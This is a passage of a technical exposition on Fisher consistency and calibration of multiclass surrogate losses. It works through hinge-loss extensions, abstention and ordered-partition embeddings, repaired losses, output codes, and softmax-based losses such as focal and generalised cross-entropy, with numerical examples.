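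Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, state the same condition in terms of probability vectors. For three classes, these vectors form a triangle with one corner per class. The triangle splits into three regions, according to which class is the best prediction, and the regions meet at the centre (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). For a loss to be calibrated, the supporting directions at each point of the loss region must all fit inside one of these regions. If they reach into the interiors of two, the decision rule would have to output two different classes for the same losses. For the one-vs-all hinge loss, the supporting directions at (2, 2, 2) fill a smaller triangle whose corners are the midpoints of the sides, which overlaps all three regions.

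Ramaswamy and Agarwal's version works for any table of misclassification costs. They also prove, as a partial converse, that a loss is calibrated if finitely many points of the loss region have supporting directions that together cover every p, and if the directions at each point fit inside one region.

In a symmetric loss region, most boundary points cannot cause trouble. Suppose p is a supporting direction at z, and swap the coordinates of z for classes y and y′. The swapped point is also on the boundary, so its risk under p cannot be lower than that of z. Written out, this says

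(z_y′ − z_y)(p_y − p_y′) ≥ 0.

A class with a strictly smaller loss than another is therefore at least as probable. If a single class has the smallest loss at z, it is a most probable class under every supporting direction, so the condition holds.

The condition also holds if z has only one supporting direction p, even when several classes tie for the smallest loss. If two tied classes had different probabilities under p, swapping these probabilities would give another supporting direction at z, contradicting uniqueness. The only points left to check have both a tie for the smallest loss and at least two supporting directions.

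### Why the projections must pass too

Tewari and Bartlett's main theorem is that a symmetric loss is classification calibrated if and only if the projection of its loss region onto the first i of the K losses is admissible for every i from 2 to K. Admissibility of the full region, which is the case i = K, is not enough for calibration.

The projections matter because some classes can have probability zero. If class 3 never occurs, its loss contributes nothing to the conditional risk, so a sequence of scores can let that loss grow without limit while the risk approaches its minimum. The loss vectors then have no limit in the full region, but with the class 3 coordinate removed, their limit lies on the boundary of the projection that leaves class 3 out.

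Tewari and Bartlett give an example that fails only in this way. Let the loss be L(s, k) = e^(−sₖ), with the three scores constrained to sum to zero. The loss region is the set of positive z with z₁z₂z₃ ≥ 1, which has a smooth boundary and is admissible. For p = (0.45, 0.37, 0.18), the minimising scores are about (0.37, 0.17, −0.55), which correctly predict class 1. But for p = (0.6, 0.4, 0), the scores (t, t + 1, −2t − 1) wrongly put class 2 on top, and their conditional risk of about 0.75e^(−t) approaches zero, the smallest possible value, as t grows.

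The failure comes from the projection onto the first two losses. This projection is the whole positive quadrant, because for any positive z₁ and z₂, z₃ can be made large enough to keep the product at 1 or more. Every direction therefore supports the projection at the corner (0, 0), where the two losses are equal.

The proof that admissible projections are sufficient uses the same idea. Along a sequence whose risk approaches the minimum, the loss of every class with positive probability stays bounded, but the losses of the other classes may grow without limit. Dropping the unbounded coordinates leaves a bounded sequence in one of the projections. This sequence has limit points, and admissibility applies to them.

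Wang and Scott found that several published proofs of calibration had overlooked vectors p with zero entries. They constructed a loss that meets a previously conjectured condition but fails the test when some classes have probability zero.

### Shortcuts

To show that a loss is inconsistent, one bad point in one projection is enough. Showing consistency is more work, and Tewari and Bartlett give conditions that reduce it. For a loss that treats all classes alike:

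- A region with exactly one supporting direction at every boundary point is admissible.
- If the region has kinks, only the kinks where classes tie for the smallest loss need checking.
- If the full region is admissible, a projection is also admissible provided that the projected loss vectors, before taking the convex hull, form a closed set.

The closedness condition holds if, whenever the losses on the first i classes are bounded, bounded scores can produce them. For example, it holds if the loss is a sum of φ(s_y − sⱼ) over the wrong classes j, where y is the true class and φ is a convex function that has a negative slope at zero and reaches its minimum.

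Cross-entropy does not meet the closedness condition. With three classes, the pairs (−log q₁, −log q₂) fill the set where e^(−z₁) + e^(−z₂) < 1, which excludes its boundary because softmax always gives class 3 positive probability. We can instead check this projection directly. Its boundary is the curve e^(−z₁) + e^(−z₂) = 1, which is also the boundary for two-class cross-entropy and has exactly one supporting direction at each point. The same holds for any number of classes, so all the projections are admissible, which gives another proof that cross-entropy is classification calibrated.

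### Four ways to extend a two-class loss

Tewari and Bartlett applied the test to four ways of building a multiclass loss from a two-class margin loss φ. Crammer and Singer take the largest value of φ(s_y − sⱼ) over the wrong classes, and Weston and Watkins take the sum. Lee, Lin and Wahba sum φ(−sⱼ) over the wrong classes and require the scores to sum to zero. The fourth loss, φ(s_y), uses only the true class's score and has the same sum-to-zero constraint. The table shows which combinations are consistent, and its last column gives a condition that guarantees consistency when φ is convex, non-negative and calibrated for two classes.

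| Loss when the true class is y | Hinge | Squared hinge | Exponential | Sufficient condition on φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest φ(s_y − sⱼ), j ≠ y | no | no | no | none works |
| Sum of φ(s_y − sⱼ), j ≠ y | no | yes | yes | differentiable and reaches its minimum |
| Sum of φ(−sⱼ), j ≠ y, scores sum to zero | yes | yes | yes | differentiable |
| φ(s_y), scores sum to zero | no | no | no | none works |

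All three choices of φ are consistent with two classes, so the failures come from how the multiclass loss combines the values of φ. In the first row, the maximum creates a kink even if φ is smooth. When the scores are equal, every loss is φ(0), and with three classes the supporting directions include (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). Equal scores are therefore optimal for every p in the convex hull of these vectors, including (0.45, 0.37, 0.18). In the last row, no φ gives consistency with three or more classes. Two of the scores can take any values while the others adjust to satisfy the constraint, so the projection onto two losses is always a quadrant with a bad corner.

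The exponential entry in the second row does not follow from Tewari and Bartlett's own conditions, because e^(−t) has no minimum. They say in a footnote that they included it for completeness. A later theorem by Wang and Scott covers it. They prove calibration for losses of the form γ(Σ φ(s_y − sⱼ)) under two main conditions. The function γ must be unbounded with a positive derivative everywhere, and φ must be differentiable, never increase, tend to zero as its argument grows and have a negative slope at zero. Neither function has to be convex.

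The first section's statement of Zhang's result for the construction in the third row needs correcting. Following his conference paper, it required only that φ be convex, bounded below and have a negative slope at zero, but a counterexample by Tewari and Bartlett shows that these conditions are too weak. Their function φ(t) = max(1 − 2t, 2 − t, 0) meets all three, with a slope of −1 at zero, but has a kink at t = −1. For p = (0.45, 0.37, 0.18), the only minimising scores are (1, 1, −2), so classes 1 and 2 tie and the prediction may be class 2. According to Tewari and Bartlett, the journal version of Zhang's work requires φ to be differentiable at every t ≤ 0. The hinge loss satisfies this, since its only kink is at t = 1.

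### Tests that avoid the geometry

The geometric test can be hard to apply to particular losses, and later work has looked for conditions checkable with derivatives or with minimisers alone. *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification* (Wang and Scott, 2023) studies losses that depend only on score differences and treat all classes alike. Such a loss is a single function ψ of the K − 1 differences s_y − sⱼ. For cross-entropy, ψ(z) = log(1 + Σⱼ e^(−zⱼ)).

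They prove that the loss is calibrated if ψ is non-negative, twice differentiable and strictly convex, has negative partial derivatives everywhere, and goes to infinity whenever any of the differences goes to minus infinity. The function left when one difference goes to infinity must meet the same conditions, and so on down to two classes. This repeated condition plays the role of the projections, since sending a difference to infinity removes a class. For example, three-class cross-entropy becomes log(1 + e^(−z)), the two-class logistic loss.

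If two losses meet these conditions, their sum does too, so the average of cross-entropy and the multiclass exponential loss is calibrated. The condition on the slope is stricter than necessary with two classes, where the slope only has to be negative at zero. Wang and Scott leave open whether the multiclass condition can be weakened in the same way.

Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, study when calibration can be checked using only exact minimisers, without considering sequences that approach them. For zero-one error, their condition is that whenever the same scores minimise the conditional risk for two probability vectors, the two vectors have the same set of most probable classes. They prove that this implies calibration if the loss is convex and differentiable and, for each label, the scores that minimise it form a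 non-empty, bounded set. The condition is also necessary if, in addition, the loss for each label is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic.

The squared error between the scores and the one-hot label passes the test because its minimiser is s = p, so no score vector is optimal for two different probability vectors. The theorem does not cover cross-entropy, because −log qₖ has no finite minimiser.

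A weaker condition is that every minimiser leads to an optimal decision. For losses made of flat pieces, such as the hinge losses, earlier work had shown that this condition holds exactly when some decision rule makes the loss calibrated. Khurana and colleagues give a smooth surrogate for which this equivalence fails, using three labels and two possible decisions. Decision A always has a loss of 1, and decision B has a loss of 2, 1 or 0 for labels 1, 2 and 3 respectively. For each label, the surrogate is quadratic in two scores, and the scores (0, 0) are optimal whenever label 3 has probability ½. Decision B is optimal for all these probabilities, though at (½, 0, ½) it ties with A. Scores that are optimal for (½ + ε, 0, ½ − ε) must lead to A, and they approach (0, 0) as ε shrinks. For the probabilities (0, ½, ½), these scores come arbitrarily close to the minimum surrogate risk but still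 lead to A, which has an expected loss of 1, compared with ½ for B.

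## Multiclass hinge losses: which fail and which pass

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained by minimising the hinge loss, max(1 − t, 0) for a margin t, plus a penalty on large weights. With two classes and a score f between −1 and 1, the conditional risk is 1 − (2η − 1)f. This is linear in f, so its minimum is at f = −1 or f = 1 and equals 2 min(η, 1 − η), twice the lowest possible error.

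The hinge loss has several extensions to three or more classes. The table lists four, with the scores that minimise each one when p = (0.45, 0.37, 0.18). [t]₊ means max(t, 0), and y is the true class.

| Loss | Formula | Minimising scores | Minimum risk | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crammer-Singer | largest [1 − (s_y − sⱼ)]₊ over j ≠ y | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | all three classes tie |
| Weston-Watkins | sum of [1 − (s_y − sⱼ)]₊ over j ≠ y | (1, 1, 0) | 1.54 | classes 1 and 2 tie |
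| One-vs-all | [1 − s_y]₊ + sum of [1 + sⱼ]₊ over j ≠ y | (−1, −1, −1) | 2 | all three classes tie |
| Lee-Lin-Wahba | sum of [1 + sⱼ]₊ over j ≠ y, scores sum to zero | (2, −1, −1) | 1.65 | class 1 |

Only minimising the Lee-Lin-Wahba loss gives class 1 a strictly higher score than every other class. The first two losses depend only on score differences, so adding the same constant to every score does not change their values.

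### Crammer-Singer and the majority condition

The Crammer-Singer loss depends only on the gap between the true class and its highest-scoring rival. When all scores are equal, the loss is 1 for every label, so the conditional risk is 1. Raising the score of class 1 by g, for g up to 1, lowers the loss for label 1 to 1 − g and raises it for the other two labels to 1 + g. The risk becomes

0.45(1 − g) + 0.55(1 + g) = 1 + 0.1g,

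which is 1.1 at the scores (1, 0, 0). The slope is 1 − 2p₁, so a lead for class 1 lowers the risk only if its probability is above one half.

No other scores do better than equal ones here, and the proof works for any convex φ in place of the hinge. Give the pair of classes {1, 2} the weight 0.32, the pair {1, 3} the weight 0.13 and the pair {2, 3} the weight 0.05. The weights of the pairs that contain a class add up to that class's probability, for example 0.32 + 0.13 = 0.45 for class 1. The largest of several losses is at least any weighted average of them, so the conditional risk is at least

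0.32[φ(s₁ − s₂) + φ(s₂ − s₁)] + 0.13[φ(s₁ − s₃) + φ(s₃ − s₁)] + 0.05[φ(s₂ − s₃) + φ(s₃ − s₂)].

By convexity, each bracket is at least 2φ(0), so the whole sum is at least φ(0). Equal scores attain this value, and for the hinge loss no other scores do.

The squared hinge and the exponential loss are convex too, so smoothing the hinge leaves the tie in place.

Suitable weights for the pairs exist whenever no class has a probability above one half, so equal scores minimise the Crammer-Singer loss. If one class does have a probability above one half, the minimising scores put it 1 above all the others, and the prediction is correct. *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) is the usual reference for this majority condition, which is necessary and sufficient. The condition can fail even when one class is far more likely than any other. For example, with ten classes,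 one at 0.49 and the other nine at about 0.057 each, the Crammer-Singer minimiser gives all ten the same score.

### Weston-Watkins

The Weston-Watkins loss adds up the rivals' losses instead of taking the largest, which leaves fewer classes tied. At (1, 1, 0), the loss is 1 for labels 1 and 2 and 4 for label 3, so the risk is 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 4 = 1.54. The risk is higher at (1, 0, 0), which puts class 1 alone in front (0.55 × 3 = 1.65), and at (2, 1, 0), which ranks all three classes (1.64). The loss therefore separates class 3 from the others but leaves classes 1 and 2 level, and a classifier that breaks the tie in favour of class 2 is wrong 63% of the time at this input.

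The hinge's corner at a margin of 1 keeps classes 1 and 2 tied. Suppose we move a small amount u of score from class 2 to class 1, giving (1 + u, 1 − u, 0). The comparison between classes 1 and 2 lowers the risk by 2u(0.45 − 0.37) = 0.16u. Label 3's loss does not change, because its two rivals move in opposite directions. But class 2's margin over class 3 drops below 1, which adds 0.37u to the risk, while class 1's margin over class 3 rises above 1, which does not reduce the loss. In total, the risk rises by 0.21u.

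Now replace the hinge with a differentiable φ that never increases and has a negative slope at zero. If classes 1 and 2 are tied, both have the same margin m over class 3, and φ has a single slope there. The same move changes the risk at the rate

(0.45 − 0.37)(2φ′(0) + φ′(m)),

which is negative, so a tie between classes of unequal probability cannot be optimal. The squared hinge, for instance, has the minimising scores (0.43, 0.34, 0), with class 1 on top. Tewari and Bartlett reach the same conclusion from the shape of the loss region, which has a vertex at (1, 1, 4) for the ordinary hinge and no such vertex for the squared one.

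The Weston-Watkins loss identifies the most probable class under broader conditions than Crammer-Singer does. In *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions*, Wang and Scott (2020) proved that the argmax of the Weston-Watkins minimiser is the most probable class under either the majority condition or symmetric label noise. Symmetric label noise means that one class has a probability α above 1/K and the others share the rest equally. The ten-class example above meets this condition, and would still meet it with α = 0.11.

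With three classes and probabilities in decreasing order, the Weston-Watkins minimiser picks out class 1 exactly when p₁ is above one half or p₂ is below one third. The running example meets neither condition, but (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) meets the second. In the triangle of all three-class probability vectors, Crammer-Singer fails on a quarter of the area and Weston-Watkins on a sixth. This difference fits the experiments by Doğan and colleagues that Wang and Scott set out to explain, in which the Weston-Watkins SVM kept working without a majority class and the Crammer-Singer SVM did not.

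### One-vs-all and Lee-Lin-Wahba

The one-vs-all hinge loss also depends on a majority class. If a class has probability above one half, it scores +1, the rest score −1, and the prediction is right. Otherwise every class scores −1, as in the running example.

Ramaswamy, Babu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Consistency of Output Code Based Learning Algorithms*, showed that no other rule for choosing a class from the scores makes this loss consistent. For small ε, the probabilities (⅓ + ε, ⅓ − ε/2, ⅓ − ε/2) and the same vector with its first two entries swapped both have (−1, −1, −1) as their only minimiser, although their most probable classes differ. The Crammer-Singer loss has the same problem when its minimiser gives every class the same score.

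Lee, Lin and Wahba keep the wrong-class part of the one-vs-all loss and require the scores to sum to zero. Their conditional risk is

Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ)[1 + sⱼ]₊.

Because the scores sum to zero, the quantities 1 + sⱼ sum to K. If none of them is negative, minimising the risk means dividing a total of K among the classes, where each unit given to class j adds 1 − pⱼ to the risk. The risk is smallest when the most probable class gets the whole total, which gives it a score of K − 1 and every other class a score of −1. Letting some scores fall below −1 cannot lower the risk, because it increases the total that the other classes must share. The minimum risk is K(1 − maxₖ pₖ), or 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 in the running example.

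The loss still has a corner at −1, and the losing classes' scores are exactly −1, but the corner does not break consistency because the winning class has a higher score. The lowest possible risk is 1.77 when class 2 is tied for the lead and 2.00 when class 3 is, both above the minimum. However, consistency does not guarantee good results from a limited model. Fathony, Asif and colleagues (2018), in *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification*, point to experiments in which this loss often did poorly on data with few features.

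### What the inconsistent losses estimate

An inconsistent hinge loss still has a well-defined target, although it is a different one from zero-one error. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2019), in *An Embedding Framework for Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, developed a way to find it for polyhedral losses, which are convex and made of finitely many flat pieces. Suppose a task has a finite list of possible predictions, each with a known loss for every label. A surrogate embeds the task if each prediction can be assigned its own score vector so that

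1. the surrogate's losses at that score vector equal the losses of the prediction, and
2. the prediction is optimal for p exactly when its score vector minimises the conditional risk for p.

If a polyhedral surrogate embeds a task, it is consistent for that task under some rule for turning scores into predictions. Every polyhedral surrogate embeds some task, as *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025) recounts. *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022) applies the embedding framework to several inconsistent losses to find the tasks for which they are consistent.

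The Crammer-Singer loss fits a different task, classification with an option to abstain. In this task, a right answer has loss 0, a wrong answer has loss 1 and abstaining has loss one half, so the best policy is to name a class only if its probability is at least one half. In the running example, naming class 1 has an expected loss of 0.55, so abstaining is better. The Crammer-Singer losses are (0, 2, 2) at the scores (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) at (0, 0, 0), exactly twice this task's losses for naming class 1 and for abstaining. The all-zero vector is therefore the correct solution for this task.

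In *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015) proved that Crammer-Singer is consistent for this task if the classifier predicts the top class only when its score leads the runner-up's by more than a threshold τ between 0 and 1, and abstains otherwise. The excess abstention cost is at most the excess Crammer-Singer risk divided by 2 min(τ, 1 − τ), so the bound is tightest at τ = ½. The one-vs-all hinge is also consistent if the classifier abstains unless some score exceeds a threshold, and its bound is tightest when that threshold is zero. With enough data, both methods predict the majority class where one exists and abstain elsewhere.

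The same authors adapted both losses to any abstention cost α up to one half. They suspect higher costs are fundamentally harder. When α is below one half, at most one class can reach the required probability of 1 − α, so the classifier only has to check whether any class does. Above one half, several classes can reach it, and the classifier must also find the most probable one.

The task that Weston-Watkins embeds is a coarse ranking. Wang and Scott call the possible predictions ordered partitions. An ordered partition divides the classes into groups S₁, S₂, and so on, ranked from most to least likely, with at least two groups. The corresponding scores are 0 for the first group, −1 for the second, −2 for the third, and so on. If there are two groups, the expected loss is

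|S₁| − 1 + K · P(Y not in S₁),

where |S₁| is the number of classes in the first group. A larger first group is more likely to contain the label but has a higher fixed cost. Each further group adds a similar term. For the running example, the expected losses are:

| Ordered partition | Scores | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| class 1, then classes 2 and 3 | (0, −1, −1) | 0 + 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 |
| classes 1 and 2, then class 3 | (0, 0, −1) | 1 + 3 × 0.18 = 1.54 |
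| class 1, then class 2, then class 3 | (0, −1, −2) | 2 × 0.55 + 3 × 0.18 = 1.64 |

These are the Weston-Watkins risks computed earlier. Three classes have twelve such partitions. Wang and Scott found by computer search that, for three to seven classes, every partition is the unique best answer for some p. The loss therefore distinguishes more cases than Crammer-Singer, which has only four answers for three classes.

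An embedding guarantees that some decision rule works, but that rule may not be the argmax. A recent correction to a theorem about structured SVMs, which predict objects such as sequences or trees, turns on this point. Their loss is

maxⱼ [ℓ(y, j) + sⱼ − s_y],

where ℓ(y, j) is the cost of predicting j when the truth is y. Crammer-Singer is the special case in which every mistake costs 1. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, proved that with more than two outputs this loss can be consistent only if ℓ is a distance and, for any three outputs, some output lies on a shortest route between each pair of them. Zero-one loss fails the condition, because all classes are at distance 1 from one another and none lies between two others. The same paper stated that the loss is consistent, with the argmax rule, whenever ℓ is the distance between points of a tree.

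Fei and Luo (2026), in *Common Geodesics Do Not Guarantee Fisher Consistency of the Structured SVM*, found that the statement about trees holds for the argmax only if the tree is a single unbranched path. Their smallest counterexample has a centre and three leaves, with each leaf at distance 1 from the centre and 2 from the other leaves. If each leaf has probability ⅓, the best prediction is the centre, with an expected cost of 1 compared with 4/3 for a leaf. But scores of −1 for the centre and 0 for each leaf also minimise the surrogate risk, and their argmax is a leaf. The original proof checked the argmax only at the embedded score vectors and missed the other minimisers. For trees, the failure occurs only when some outputs have probability zero.

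### Repairs

Liu proposed making the inconsistent extensions consistent by either bounding the scores or truncating the hinge so that it stops rising at some point.

The simplest extension, [1 − s_y]₊ with scores that sum to zero, shows the effect of bounding the scores. In the running example, its minimiser is (1, 1, −2), which has a risk of 0.54 and ties classes 1 and 2. If every score must be at least −1/(K − 1), which is −½ for three classes, then no score can exceed 1 and the loss is 1 − s_y. Minimising the risk then means maximising Σₖ pₖsₖ, and the solution is (1, −½, −½), which gives class 1 the highest score.

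Truncation caps the Crammer-Singer loss at 1. Giving class 1 a lead of 1 now reduces the loss for label 1 to zero without raising the loss for the other labels above 1. The risk falls from 1 at equal scores to 0.55 at (1, 0, 0), so equal scores no longer minimise it. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves that, with a capped loss of this type, a small surrogate excess guarantees a small zero-one excess, and that no useful guarantee of this form exists in general for Crammer-Singer with convex functions such as the hinge. However, the capped loss is not convex.

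Two later losses keep convexity. Fathony and colleagues started from a game in which a predictor chooses probabilities for the labels and an adversary chooses the label distribution that makes the predictor's expected error as large as possible. The adversary must match certain averages of the training data. Solving this game is equivalent to minimising a surrogate loss, which for zero-one error is

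max over S of [average score in S + 1 − 1/|S|] − s_y,

where S ranges over all non-empty sets of classes. There are 2^K − 1 such sets, but the maximum is easy to find by sorting the scores and adding classes from the top until the value stops rising.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues proposed a variant called the Restricted-Max-Margin loss, which limits the adversary to distributions under which the true class is an optimal prediction. For zero-one error, this amounts to taking the maximum only over sets that contain y. If the sets may also have at most two members, the formula gives half the Crammer-Singer loss. The three losses can therefore be compared directly on the running example:

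| Sets allowed in the maximum | Loss | Risk at (0, 0, 0) | Risk at (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most two classes, including y | half of Crammer-Singer | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| any size, including y | Restricted-Max-Margin | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| any non-empty set | adversarial | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The Crammer-Singer loss leaves out the set of all three classes. Including it raises the loss at equal scores from 0.50 to 0.67, so scoring class 1 above the others then gives a lower loss.

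To confirm that 0.55 is the minimum for both repaired losses, we extend the earlier argument from pairs to larger sets. We give weight 0.08 to the set {1}, 0.38 to {1, 2} and 0.54 to {1, 2, 3}, and divide each weight equally among the set's members. Class 1 then receives 0.08 + 0.19 + 0.18 = 0.45, class 2 receives 0.37 and class 3 receives 0.18, as required. When we use these sets to bound the loss from below, the scores cancel, leaving 0.38 × ½ + 0.54 × ⅔ = 0.55. The minimum risk equals the Bayes error, and the same construction works for any p.

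For two classes, the Restricted-Max-Margin loss is half the ordinary hinge, so it generalises the SVM. The two-class adversarial loss instead has corners at margins of −1 and 1 and is smooth at zero. The adversarial loss is consistent for any table of misclassification costs, whereas the restricted loss is inconsistent for some, such as the squared difference between ordered labels. Nowak-Vila and colleagues left open whether the restricted maximum can be computed efficiently for structured outputs.

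### Output codes

Another approach keeps the two-class loss but changes the two-class problems it is applied to. An output code is a table with a row for each class and a column for each problem. An entry of +1 or −1 gives the class's side in that problem, and 0 means that the problem leaves out the class's examples. One-vs-all has K columns. All-pairs has a column for each pair of classes, and each classifier trains only on examples from that pair.

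Ramaswamy, Babu and colleagues proved that one-vs-all is consistent for zero-one error with any two-class loss that is strictly proper composite and has a continuous inverse link. Logistic, exponential and squared losses qualify. The hinge loss does not, because the score that minimises it depends only on whether the class probability is above or below one half.

That is enough for all-pairs, because each classifier compares two classes, and the more probable one always has more than half of their combined probability. In the running example, class 1 has a share of 0.549 against class 2 and 0.714 against class 3, and class 2 has a share of 0.673 against class 3. The hinge classifiers get all three comparisons right, so class 1 wins two votes, class 2 one and class 3 none. The same authors proved that all-pairs with the hinge loss and voting is consistent for any number of classes. The disadvantage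 is that it needs K(K − 1)/2 classifiers, which is 499,500 for a thousand classes.

If the loss recovers class probabilities, K − 1 columns are enough. With three classes, we could train "class 1 or not" and "class 2 or not". If these give probabilities of 0.45 and 0.37, the probability of class 3 is 1 − 0.45 − 0.37 = 0.18. The decision rule must then compare all three probabilities, because an argmax over the two scores could never predict class 3.

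## Other losses built on softmax, and classes with probability zero

Many losses for neural networks keep the softmax layer and change only how they penalise a low probability on the true class. Unlike the hinge losses, none of the losses below leaves the leading classes tied. Some have no minimiser among finite scores, so a check on minimisers can miss a failure of consistency.

### The Gamma-Phi family

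A Gamma-Phi loss applies a decreasing function φ to the score difference between the true class y and each rival, adds up the results, and applies an increasing function γ to the total:

L(s, y) = γ(Σ φ(s_y − sⱼ)), summing over j ≠ y.

The Weston-Watkins loss belongs to the family, with the hinge as φ and γ(x) = x. The Crammer-Singer loss does not, because it takes the largest term instead of summing the terms. The family comes from work on boosting, which builds an accurate classifier by combining many weak ones.

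If φ(t) = e^(−t), the total depends only on q_y, the softmax probability of the true class. Each term e^(sⱼ − s_y) equals qⱼ/q_y, so the total is x = (1 − q_y)/q_y, and q_y = 1/(1 + x). Any decreasing function of q_y is therefore a Gamma-Phi loss. The table shows six of them, with the softmax vector each one leads to when p = (0.45, 0.37, 0.18).

| Loss | In terms of q_y | γ(x) | Softmax vector at the minimum |
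|---|---|---|---|
| Multiclass exponential | 1/q_y − 1 | x | (0.39, 0.36, 0.25) |
| Focal, exponent 2 | −(1 − q_y)² log q_y | (x/(1 + x))² log(1 + x) | (0.405, 0.366, 0.229) |
| Cross-entropy | −log q_y | log(1 + x) | (0.45, 0.37, 0.18) |
| Generalised cross-entropy, exponent 0.7 | (1 − q_y^0.7)/0.7 | (1 − (1 + x)^(−0.7))/0.7 | (0.64, 0.33, 0.03) |
| Savage | (1 − q_y)² | (x/(1 + x))² | (0.55, 0.45, 0) |
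| Mean absolute error | 1 − q_y | x/(1 + x) | (1, 0, 0) |

All six choose class 1, but only cross-entropy gives the true probabilities.

### Where the softmax vectors come from

Four of the losses have the form (1 − q_y^r)/r. Setting r = −1 gives the multiclass exponential loss, r = 0.7 gives the generalised cross-entropy in the table and r = 1 gives mean absolute error. Cross-entropy is the limit as r tends to zero. The conditional risk is

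(1 − Σₖ pₖqₖ^r)/r.

For r below 1, the minimum requires pₖqₖ^(r−1) to be the same for every class, since otherwise moving a little probability from one class to another would lower the risk. Solving for qₖ gives

qₖ proportional to pₖ^(1/(1−r)).

The power is ½ for the exponential loss, 1 for cross-entropy and 10/3 for r = 0.7. In the running example, raising the three probabilities to the power 10/3 gives about 0.0698, 0.0364 and 0.0033, which sum to 0.1095. Dividing by the sum gives (0.64, 0.33, 0.03).

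A positive power preserves the order of the probabilities, so the prediction is correct. Raising each qₖ to the power 1 − r and rescaling recovers p. As r approaches 1, the power grows without limit and all the probability moves to the most probable class. At r = 1 the loss is half the absolute loss from an earlier section, and its minimiser is (1, 0, 0), which does not determine p.

With two classes, the savage loss has conditional risk Σₖ pₖ(1 − qₖ)², which is minimised at q = p. With three classes, a minimum with all probabilities positive requires pₖ(1 − qₖ) to be equal across classes, which in the running example would make the probability of class 3 equal to −0.06. The minimiser therefore gives class 3 a probability of zero, although it occurs 18% of the time, and divides the total between classes 1 and 2 in the ratio 0.45 to 0.37. Softmax can only approach this minimiser as the score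 of class 3 falls towards minus infinity.

### Focal loss

The focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − q_y)^g, with g > 0, which shrinks the loss on examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently. Practitioners use it mainly when some classes are much rarer than others. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that its minimiser gives the Bayes classifier for every g > 0, but that the loss, unlike cross-entropy, is not strictly proper.

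The size of the distortion depends on g and on the number of classes. Whenever the largest output at the minimum is between one half and 1, it is below the true probability of that class. With two classes, the minimiser always understates the probability of the likelier class unless the two are equally likely or one of them is certain. With many classes it can overstate the largest probability instead, which the same authors found numerically with as few as five classes, for g up to 0.03. In the running example, g = 2 gives class 1 a probability of 0.405 instead of 0.45.

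The distortion is reversible. At the minimum, the derivative of each class's contribution to the risk must be the same, and solving this condition for p gives

pₖ = h(qₖ)/Σⱼ h(qⱼ), where h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^g − g(1 − v)^(g−1) v log v].

Applying this to (0.405, 0.366, 0.229) with g = 2 gives (0.45, 0.37, 0.18). The transformation has no parameters to fit and never changes the predicted class.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues first tested the transformation on artificial data with one input dimension, three classes and known probabilities. Networks trained with cross-entropy and with focal loss at g = 1 and g = 5 had about the same error rate, but the focal-loss networks understated the probabilities. The transformation corrected almost all of this understatement. On photographs, it improved the confidence estimates of a 110-layer network on SVHN, a set of house-number images, but made them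 worse on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images of objects.

The paper's explanation is that a large network trained on limited data tends to be overconfident, and the focal loss's underconfidence partly cancels this. Correcting the underconfidence therefore leaves the network overconfident. The experiments fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the exponent that gave the best raw confidence estimates rose from 0 for an 8-layer network to 2 for a 110-layer one, and to 3 when the 110-layer network had only a tenth of the data.

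### Robustness to wrong labels, and its price

*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) presents generalised cross-entropy, along with a truncated version, as a way to train networks when some labels are wrong. The gradient shows how it helps. The derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's score is

- −(1 − q_y) for cross-entropy,
- −q_y^0.7 (1 − q_y) for generalised cross-entropy with exponent 0.7, and
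- −q_y(1 − q_y) for mean absolute error.

Suppose a network has learned a pattern and is then trained on an example whose recorded label contradicts it, so that q_y = 0.01. The derivative has size 0.99 under cross-entropy, 0.039 under generalised cross-entropy and 0.0099 under mean absolute error. A wrong label therefore has much less influence on the weights under the last two losses. The same is true of a correct label on an example that is difficult for the network, because these losses do not distinguish the two cases.

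Unlike cross-entropy, these losses are not convex in the scores. A convex function that rises along a line keeps rising at least as fast from then on, so a bounded convex function of the scores must be constant. Mean absolute error and the savage loss never exceed 1, and generalised cross-entropy with exponent 0.7 never exceeds 1.43, so none of the three is convex. The focal loss is unbounded, but it is not convex either, because it curves slightly downwards where the true class's score is far below the highest score.

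Non-convexity makes a bad starting point harder to leave. If the softmax vector in the running example is (0.001, 0.998, 0.001), the derivative of the conditional risk with respect to the score of class 1 is −0.449 under cross-entropy and about −0.00008 under mean absolute error. Both have the correct sign, but the derivative under mean absolute error is more than 5,000 times smaller. Consistency concerns only the lowest point of the risk, not how long gradient descent takes to reach it.

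### Fenchel-Young losses

Another way to generalise cross-entropy preserves convexity. It replaces softmax itself, and the loss changes with it. Choose a convex function Ω on probability vectors, and turn scores into the probability vector q̂(s) that maximises Σₖ sₖqₖ − Ω(q). The Fenchel-Young loss is

L(s, y) = max_q [Σₖ sₖqₖ − Ω(q)] + Ω(e_y) − s_y,

where e_y is the one-hot vector for class y. The maximum of linear functions is convex, so the loss is convex in the scores. If Ω(q) = Σₖ qₖ log qₖ, the negative of the Shannon entropy, then q̂ is softmax and the loss is cross-entropy.

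Averaging over the labels and adding and subtracting Ω(p) splits the conditional risk in the same way as for cross-entropy:

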